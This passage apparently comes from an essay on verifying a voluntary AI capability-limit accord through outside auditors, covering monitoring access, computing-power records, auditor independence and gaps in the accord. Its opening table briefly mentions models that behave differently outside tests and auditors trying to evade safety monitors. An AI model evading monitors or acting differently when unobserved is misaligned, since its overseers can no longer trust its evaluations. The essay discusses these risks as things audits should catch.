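| It has not manipulated the loss | Training code and data, and enough computing power to train out any hidden handicap | Unusual methods that the rules do not define as manipulation |
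| It has not made up for the limit with reinforcement learning | Records of how it uses its computing power, and tests of the finished model | Better methods that need little extra computing power |
| Its safeguards justify a higher limit | Access to the monitors, and permission to try to evade them | Behaviour that a model shows only outside tests |

Anthropic has offered roughly this kind of access. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and follow measurements such as how much AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Data on computing power would be especially useful under a perplexity limit,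 because evaluators could use them to see whether work was moving into reinforcement learning.

Such auditors could also supply the kind of information that seemed to encourage restraint in the race experiment. They could confirm to competitors that a company had kept its safeguards without revealing how capable its newest model was. Because competitors would not learn how far ahead the company was, this would reduce the danger that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

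Auditors have less influence if the company they examine can choose and replace them. At Byron, Exelon tested the flow meters thoroughly only after a regulator kept asking questions. An auditor working under a voluntary accord can report a breach but cannot make the company reduce its model's capability.

The accord also leaves out some competitors. In Barrett and Dannenberg's games, the group included everyone whose choices could cause the catastrophe. None of the six companies that agreed to hire auditors is Chinese, so even perfect audits would not show them whether developers in China were keeping to the limit.
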